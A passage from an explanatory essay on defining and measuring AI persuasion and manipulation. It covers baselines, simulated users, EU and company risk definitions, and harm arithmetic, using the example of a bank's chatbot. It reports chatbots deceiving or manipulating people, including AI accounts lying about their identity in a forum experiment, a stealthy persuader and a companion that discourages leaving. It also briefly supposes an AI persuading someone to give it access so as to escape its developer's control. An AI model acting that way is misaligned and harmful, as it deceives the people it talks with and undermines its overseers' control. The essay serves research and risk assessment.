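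A more serious problem arises when people choose whether to receive the message. Suppose the bank offers the chatbot to 1,000 savers, 300 of whom would choose B anyway. Only 200 use it, including 120 who would choose B anyway, and the chatbot wins over 60 of the other 80. Suppose also that it would have won over none of the 800 who didn't use it. The share choosing B rises from 30% to 36%, and only 20% of savers used the chatbot, so the formula gives 100 × 0.06 / (0.2 × 0.7), or about 43%.

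The true rate is 60 / 80, or 75%, among the users and 60 / 700, or about 9%, among all the savers. The formula's figure isn't the rate for any group, because it combines the effect on users with the share of all savers left to convince. Jun and Lee conclude that comparing such figures across studies is generally invalid. The problem disappears if everyone in the treatment group has the conversation and nobody in the control group does, as in most laboratory experiments with chatbots.

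### Missing and one-sided baselines

A study without a control group can mistake ordinary changes for persuasion. Suppose the bank recruits savers who are unusually enthusiastic about fund A. Some of them were just feeling optimistic that day and would rate A lower next time even if nobody talked to them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested for regression to the mean in a study of conspiracy theories. They kept only participants who rated their belief in a theory at least 50 out of 100, which makes some regression likely. Belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed their theory with an AI, and by 1.4 points among those who discussed an unrelated topic. Regression could therefore explain only a small part of the fall. A before-and-after study without a control group couldn't have shown this, however many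 people took part.

A control group can also receive a persuasive message. Akbulut and colleagues' cards favoured one option, so their studies measure the AI's advantage over persuasive cards rather than its whole effect. Suppose 20% of savers choose B with no message, 35% after reading one-sided cards and 45% after talking to the chatbot. The chatbot's whole effect is 25 percentage points, but its advantage over the cards is only 10.

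The easiest way to spot a one-sided control is to check what the control group read and how much its members changed. The cards strengthened 58% of preferences in health but only 17% in finance. Akbulut and colleagues presented the health cards as reviews from focus groups, which participants may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. The AI's poor results in health may therefore be partly due to more persuasive cards. Comparing a chatbot with cards still helps in deciding whether the chatbot is riskier than a leaflet, but comparing both with a neutral group would show how persuasive each is.

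### Ratings, actions and later effects

Researchers often ask people what they think and treat the answer as a sign of what they will do. But in the petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving information about the issue was one of the best of eight strategies for increasing support, yet it increased signing the least. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that could combine all the others.

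Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. An attitude survey would therefore miss many of the people the AI had moved to act. The bank might likewise find that its chatbot barely changes opinions of fund B but gets savers who already like B to fill in the form.

Measures of what people do can also mislead. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance studies, a participant could stake the extra bonus as confidently after rejecting the AI's advice as after accepting it. Asking to see an adviser may reflect either commitment or doubt.

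Even a rating may not measure the intended belief. If the statement people rate includes their own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, a lower rating may mean only that they gave up one of those reasons. Costello and colleagues therefore had some participants rate a version that left those reasons out. Belief fell by 13.3 points on this version and by 10.9 on the usual one, a difference that could be due to chance, so the wording doesn't explain the drop.

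A single measurement straight after a conversation can't show how long an effect lasts. In an earlier part of their study, Velez and colleagues asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which presented a more positive view of it to some of them. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later.

Some effects do not appear to shrink over time. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot tried to change the moral judgements of about 50 people. Their average score on an index of movement in the intended direction was 0.087 immediately afterwards and 0.158 two weeks later. Later measurements need a control group as much as the first one does, because scores for a neutral conversation also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030. The difference between the two conversations therefore grew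 only from 0.107 to 0.128, which is too little to show that the effect increased in so small a sample.

### Participants who guess the purpose

People who realise that a study is about persuasion may try to please the researchers by saying they have changed their minds, or refuse to change them because they feel manipulated. Akbulut and colleagues tried to prevent this with cover stories, such as telling participants in the finance studies that they were testing an investment platform.

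Researchers can also check whether participants are changing their answers to please them by telling some participants the study's purpose. When Costello and colleagues told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the announcement. If people had been trying to please the researchers, the announcement would probably have made the fall larger. But the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points. The announcement may also have made some people more compliant and others more resistant, and these effects may have cancelled out.

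Warning people about an AI can affect them differently from describing it neutrally. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed a general warning to randomly chosen people before they talked with a persuasive AI, and found that it helped protect them against persuasion. Studies that describe the AI differently may therefore get different results even if they use the same model and arguments.

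Another check is to ask participants afterwards whether they thought the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and compare their answers with the control group's. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the stealthy chatbot 0.13 points higher than the ordinary one on a five-point scale. Some had evidently noticed something, although the chatbot was instructed not to arouse suspicion.

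Measuring again much later also helps. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that participants who were only saying what researchers wanted to hear would be unlikely to show an effect months afterwards. A lasting effect is good evidence that some of the change was real, but it can't show how much of the much larger initial effect was real.

### Simulated users

A language model can play both the saver and the bank's chatbot, which lets researchers run thousands of conversations cheaply and test potentially harmful messages without exposing real people to them. But the simulated saver may not change her mind the way a real one would.

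*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compares six language models with 391 people in the UK who had read online comments about three topics. Each model simulated each person from a description of their demographics and personality. The models took neutral positions too often. They also changed position more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts, and couldn't rank the comments by how convincing people found them.

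Because of these errors, counting how many simulated savers change their rating at all would overstate the effect, while measuring how far each saver's rating moves would understate it. A model that can't identify which comments people find convincing is also unreliable for judging which of two chatbots is more persuasive.

The simulations worked better when the models were given each person's actual initial opinion. Five of the six models then showed no systematic bias towards one side, though some still made large errors about individuals. For the bank, this means collecting real savers' opinions before simulating their conversations, and checking at least some of the results against what those savers do.

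Simulated users can distort even propensity, which seems to depend only on the chatbot. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the share of responses containing a manipulative cue rose from 30.3% to 64.5% for the AI told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% for the AI given only a goal. They think the simulated participants probably behaved differently from real ones. In some simulations, the participants were told to resist and challenge the AI's suggestions, which may have given the AI more opportunities to use pressure.

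## Comparing risks under one definition

Suppose a bank knows how often its chatbot attempts persuasion and how many savers change their choice as a result. It can use these figures to judge whether its chatbot is more dangerous than another company's only if both companies counted the same thing. Lawmakers and AI developers have written definitions that companies could use, but they differ on what a system must change, how it must do so and how much harm must follow.

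### Laws, codes and company rules

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, whose final text Kong quotes, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques (ones that work below a person's awareness) or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes somebody significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act's preamble mentions serious effects on physical health, psychological health and financial interests.

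The ban applies only if all these conditions hold, so it doesn't cover a lie about fund B if the most a saver could lose is a few pounds. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers widened the original proposal to cover changes in behaviour that nobody intended. This can be reconciled with the word "purposefully" if that word applies to the technique and not to its effect. Suppose a bank designs its chatbot to frighten savers only so that they keep reading. If frightened savers then move their pensions and lose them, the ban could apply even though the bank never wanted them to move their pensions.

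The EU also has a *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the Act. Its safety chapter concerns only the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow this chapter must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

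The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A distorted belief is therefore enough to meet this definition, whereas Article 5 requires a decision. The targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, and the feared harm is to democracy and fundamental rights. Companies are still working out which situations to test for, and CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of the Code's signatories discussed how to identify them.

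Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025. In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, and if this is reasonably likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderately strict security for models that reach it, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

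OpenAI (2023) defined persuasion risk without requiring any particular harm. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles its most serious risks, asked what kind of human persuasion a model could replace at almost no cost:

- **Low:** a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person.
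- **High:** a "country-wide change agent".
- **Critical:** content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. Kong notes that in 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for political persuasion through text.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit these criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what the company would do instead, including restricting political campaigning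 with its tools and investigating misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be changing its approach, and that AI's persuasive power in politics was "still a contested issue".

OpenAI still considers manipulation in a separate document. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for the Code's other three risks, presumably to meet European requirements.

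| Document | What the system must change | By what means | What harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 5(1)(a) | Behaviour, through a decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Significant harm to a person or group, actual or reasonably likely |
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | Behaviour or beliefs | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | Possible harm to democracy and fundamental rights |
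| Google, 2026 | Beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts | Manipulative capabilities that somebody could misuse | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Beliefs, or actions based on them | Any content, static or interactive | None, since the level depends on how persuasive the content is |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Not tracked | Not tracked | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |

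The same evidence can therefore lead to different conclusions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports experiments in which models beat elite debaters and professional canvassers. Those models would be at least a medium risk on OpenAI's 2023 scale, and perhaps a high one, depending on what "country-wide change agent" means. The result isn't enough to meet Google's threshold, because raising a few more pence for charity doesn't show that a model could cause severe harm. Under Article 5, a model's general skill matters less than what a particular product does to its users.

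### Five cases under four definitions

Researchers' definitions differ at least as much as the official ones. Consider five invented cases:

- **Honest advocacy with an undisclosed lean.** The bank tells its chatbot to favour fund B. The chatbot uses only accurate and relevant facts, but doesn't mention the instruction.
- **Invented evidence.** To make a sale, the chatbot makes up a study showing that B is safe.
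- **A hallucinated fact.** The chatbot gets B's past returns wrong by accident, and a saver relies on the figure.
- **A companion that discourages leaving.** A chatbot that a company sells as a virtual friend answers every goodbye with "You're leaving me already?" A lonely user stays longer each night and gradually stops seeing her friends.
- **A threat.** The chatbot tells a saver that the bank will close her account unless she moves to B, and she can't manage without the account.

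We assume that each case changes what the person does and that this significantly harms her, so any disagreement comes from the rest of the definition.

| Case | Persuasion for Burtell and Woodside? | Persuasion for El-Sayed and colleagues? | Manipulation for Susser and colleagues? | Banned by Article 5(1)(a)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest advocacy with an undisclosed lean | Yes | Yes, rational | Probably not | Probably not |
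| Invented evidence | Yes | Yes, manipulative | Yes | Yes |
| Hallucinated fact | Yes | Yes, manipulative | No | Probably not |
| Companion that discourages leaving | Only if a belief changes | Yes, manipulative | Only if the influence is hidden and intentional | Probably, if somebody designed it to do this |
| Threat | Yes | Probably not, since it is coercion | No | Unclear |

For Burtell and Woodside, the threat counts as persuasion because it changes what the saver expects the bank to do. The companion may not count, because its user might stay out of guilt without believing anything new. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition excludes the threat because it is coercion, but includes the companion because it also covers changes in behaviour.

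The hallucinated fact counts as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition but not under Susser and colleagues', because nobody intended it. It probably also falls outside Article 5, since an accident is hard to describe as a purposefully deceptive technique.

Suppose a regulator reviews 1,000 harmful conversations of these five kinds. In 600, the chatbot argued honestly but didn't disclose its lean. In 50 it invented evidence, and in 200 it hallucinated a fact. Another 140 involve the companion, and 10 involve a threat.

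Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, 990 of these conversations contain persuasion, and 390 of those contain manipulation. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, 50 to 190 contain manipulation, depending on how the regulator classifies the companion. Burtell and Woodside's definition gives 860 to 1,000 cases of persuasion. Article 5 would cover 50 to 200. If four agencies each used a different definition and published only their totals, a reader might conclude that manipulation was several times as common in one agency's area as in another's, even though all four read the same transcripts.

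Some of this spread is reasonable, because a ban should cover less than a research programme. Companies need to know what could get them fined, while researchers may want to study honest arguments too. But the agencies could record all 1,000 conversations under one general definition, then report how many also met the conditions for a ban.

### From changed decisions to harm

With a shared definition, a risk assessor can compare two systems step by step. Suppose the bank's chatbot talks to a million savers and tries to sell fund B to 10% of them, and 2% of those decide differently than they otherwise would have. A lender's chatbot talks to 100,000 borrowers, but it tries to sell half of them insurance that few need, and it changes the decisions of 15% of that half.

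The number of changed decisions is:

people reached × share it tries to persuade × share of those whose decisions change

For the bank, this gives 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 2,000 changed decisions. For the lender, it gives 100,000 × 0.50 × 0.15 = 7,500. The lender's chatbot changes almost four times as many decisions, although it reaches a tenth as many people.

The assessor then multiplies by the probability that a changed decision does harm and by the average size of that harm:

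| | Bank's chatbot | Lender's chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed decisions | 2,000 | 7,500 |
| Probability of harm | 10% | 80% |
| Average loss when there is harm | £4,000 | £60 |
| Expected total loss | £800,000 | £360,000 |

The bank's chatbot now looks worse, because the 200 savers it harms lose much more than the 6,000 people the lender's chatbot harms. The ranking therefore also depends on whether the assessor cares more about total loss or the number of people harmed.

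These rankings make sense only if "changed" means the same thing for both systems. Suppose the bank didn't track decisions, but found that 30% of the savers its chatbot tried to persuade, or 30,000 people, had a higher opinion of fund B afterwards. Anyone who compared this number with the lender's 7,500 changed decisions would conclude that the bank's chatbot was four times as influential, when it had changed far fewer decisions than the lender's. If an assessor multiplied the 30,000 by the probability and size of the harm, the expected loss would come to £12 million, 15 times the correct figure.

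The assessor also has to check which people each percentage describes. The 2% applies to savers the chatbot tried to persuade, who may be easier to convince than the rest. If a study reports a persuasion rate instead, the assessor must also multiply by the share of savers who weren't already going to choose B. Small percentages are also hard to measure. If the bank knows its 2% only to within 1.5 percentage points, the expected loss could be anywhere from £200,000 to £1.4 million, and the assessor can't be sure which chatbot is worse.

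Adding up individual losses doesn't work for every kind of harm. If an AI system gets 7,500 voters to switch from the leading candidate to her opponent, the gap between them changes by 15,000 votes. This would reverse the result if she was going to win by 10,000 votes, but not if she was going to win by 500,000. Adding up losses also leaves out process harm, so an assessor who cares about it should report the number of manipulative attempts separately.

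The same arithmetic helps explain why persuasion fits badly into OpenAI's current criteria. If each person harmed by a chatbot loses $5,000 on average, it would have to harm 40 million people to cause $200 billion in damage. The most worrying political cases, such as a stolen election, are hard to measure in dollars or deaths. A threshold in those units may therefore exclude persuasion even if it is dangerous.

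### Seven studies and their variation

An assessor who can't run an experiment might try to take the share of changed decisions from published research. In December 2025, Hölbling and colleagues published a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of earlier studies comparing language models with human persuaders. They found seven suitable studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons.

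On average, the models and the humans were about equally persuasive. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, and the data were compatible with anything from a small human advantage (0.05) to a small AI advantage (0.09). Because this difference measures the models' effect relative to that of the humans they competed with, a value near zero is compatible with both having influenced people.

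The 12 results varied a lot around the average. About 76% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies, and the rest was chance variation from testing different people. The studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on topics from vaccination to politics. Some models wrote a single message, while others held a conversation.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Ten of the 12 comparisons measured attitudes, one measured intentions, and one measured behaviour. Two of the ten asked people only how effective they thought a message was. Where a study had several measures, Hölbling and colleagues chose the one closest to an actual change in belief or behaviour, but for some studies they had no measure of such a change. They warn that ratings of a message may overestimate how well it works.

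Hölbling and colleagues then tried to explain the variation. Neither the model, the topic nor the format made a clear difference individually, but together they accounted for 82% of the real differences between studies. In this combined analysis, models were far more persuasive relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. But the analysis estimated six numbers from 12 results, so it could easily have fitted chance patterns, as the researchers acknowledge. It also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The studies had tested GPT-3 only with single messages and Claude only in conversations. GPT-4 was the only model they tested in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health.

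The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the meta-analysis doesn't include the experiments with debaters and canvassers. Its average probably underestimates how persuasive current models are. But even an updated average shouldn't be used to estimate how many savers a particular chatbot will influence, mainly because the results vary.

### The gap between experiments and ordinary life

Even an accurate experiment measures only what happens once people are in the conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that strong results in experiments have not led to persuasion outside them. His main example is the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. If the advertisements had worked, we would expect Republicans to have beaten their polls, but the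 polls underestimated Democrats by about four percentage points in key races.

This is fairly good evidence against a very large effect, but weak evidence against a small one. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a half-point effect. Also, most of the money went to advertisements, while the strongest experimental results come from conversations.

Tadepalli's evidence on conversations is more informative. When one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If a campaign like this texted a million people, about 17,000 would reply and between 1,700 and 3,400 would stay that long. Even if the chatbot changed the votes of 5% of those who replied, that would be 850 votes. In an experiment, by contrast, nearly everybody has the conversation because the researchers pay them to.

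Covert propaganda also seems to have reached few people. In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and a more skilful one might have escaped notice.

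Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reaches a similar conclusion. He accepts that AI can change people's minds but thinks that getting their attention is harder. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. A model can write an argument for almost nothing, but the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which AI doesn't remove. The total saving is therefore only 25% to 52%, which is useful to a campaign but not revolutionary.

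Savers come to the bank's chatbot with a question, so it already has their attention, unlike an election ad. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that an assistant may still get few chances to argue for something its users never bring up. But a saver who asks which fund to buy has brought up the very subject on which the bank wants to influence her. We can therefore learn little about this risk from evidence on election advertising.

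Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes an experiment outside the laboratory in which researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on a forum where people discuss views they are willing to change. It changed more minds than about 98% of the human users. In OpenAI's own test, where paid raters judged arguments of the kind people write on that forum, the same model had reached only about the 78th percentile. The secret experiment was unethical, and some of the AI accounts lied about who they were, with one posing as a rape victim. Linch argues that the lying makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI to cause serious harm will also lie. But the forum's users had invited others to change their minds, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to people who hadn't.

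Part of this dispute is about definitions. Simon treats persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. Tadepalli considers AI that directly communicates information and opinions, and leaves out cases such as AI that controls a social network's recommendations. Linch includes deception, relationship-building and capturing people's attention, and guesses that AI is between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at this broader set of skills. A successful romance scam run by a chatbot would count as AI persuasion for Linch but not for Simon. It helps to agree on whether that scam counts before asking whether AI persuades people in ordinary life.

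### Objections to a general definition

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object that most experiments treat persuasion as one person's reaction to one message. Communication scholars have criticised this view for decades because it ignores how people interpret a message and who they think is behind it. Wardle and colleagues prefer to treat persuasion as a process that unfolds over time and may also change people's behaviour or where they look for information.

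They support this with transcripts from an earlier study, in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories fell on average, but the people most invested in their theory often resisted. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one told it that it interpreted everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Researchers usually assume that people trust a chatbot more if it seems human, but these participants saw human faults in it and trusted it less. The same reply can also sound like expert advice to one person and a company's script to another.

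In experiments that use conversations, researchers typically give the model a paragraph of instructions, and what it writes then depends on what each participant says. Two people in the same experimental group may therefore read quite different arguments.

These are good reasons to read transcripts, ask people what they think the chatbot is and follow them for longer, but weaker reasons to reject a general definition. Jones and Bergen's definition doesn't limit persuasion to a single message, a single attitude or a short period. It also covers someone who argues with a chatbot for a month and ends up reading different newspapers.

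The objection is harder to answer when the influence spreads between people. Suppose thousands of AI accounts praise fund B, and a saver who never reads them hears from her brother that everyone is buying it. She changes her mind through her own thinking, without direct contact with an AI system. A study comparing readers of the accounts with non-readers would put her in the control group, and her change would make the accounts look less effective than they were. Researchers would do better to compare whole groups, such as towns where the accounts were active and towns where they weren't. The definition can still cover her case if it counts indirect influence.

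A single definition also may not suit a bank, an election and a companion chatbot. A bank is concerned with where people put their money, whereas with conspiracy theories the belief itself may be the harm. The official definitions differ partly because a court usually looks at harm that has happened or was likely, while a developer wants a warning before its model harms anyone.

But people can share a general definition and still use specific measures for each setting. Doctors do something similar when they agree on what an infection is but use different tests for the lungs and the blood. The definition would settle which cases belong together, and each setting would have its own rule for what to measure, when to measure it and what harm to record. For example:

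| Setting | Change to measure | When to measure it | Harm to record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank's chatbot | Which fund people choose | When the money moves, and a year later | Losses that savers can't afford |
| Election | Whom people vote for, and whether they vote | On election day | A changed result |
| Conspiracy theory | Belief in the theory | Straight after the conversation, and months later | The false belief, and what people do because of it |
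| Companion chatbot | Time spent, and attempts to leave that the user gives up | Every week for several months | Lost sleep, money or friendships |
| AI system trying to escape its developer's control | Whether someone gives it access it shouldn't have | As soon as it happens | Loss of control over the system |

Each row would still need a baseline, and all the teams could use the same format to record the mechanism and whether the persuasion was rational or manipulative. If fearmongering worked at the bank, the team studying elections would know to look for it.

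The companion is the hardest of these to measure. Each evening, its user decides to stay a little longer, but she never decides to give up her friends. Because there is no one large decision to find and no single evening does her significant harm, researchers have to add up many small decisions.
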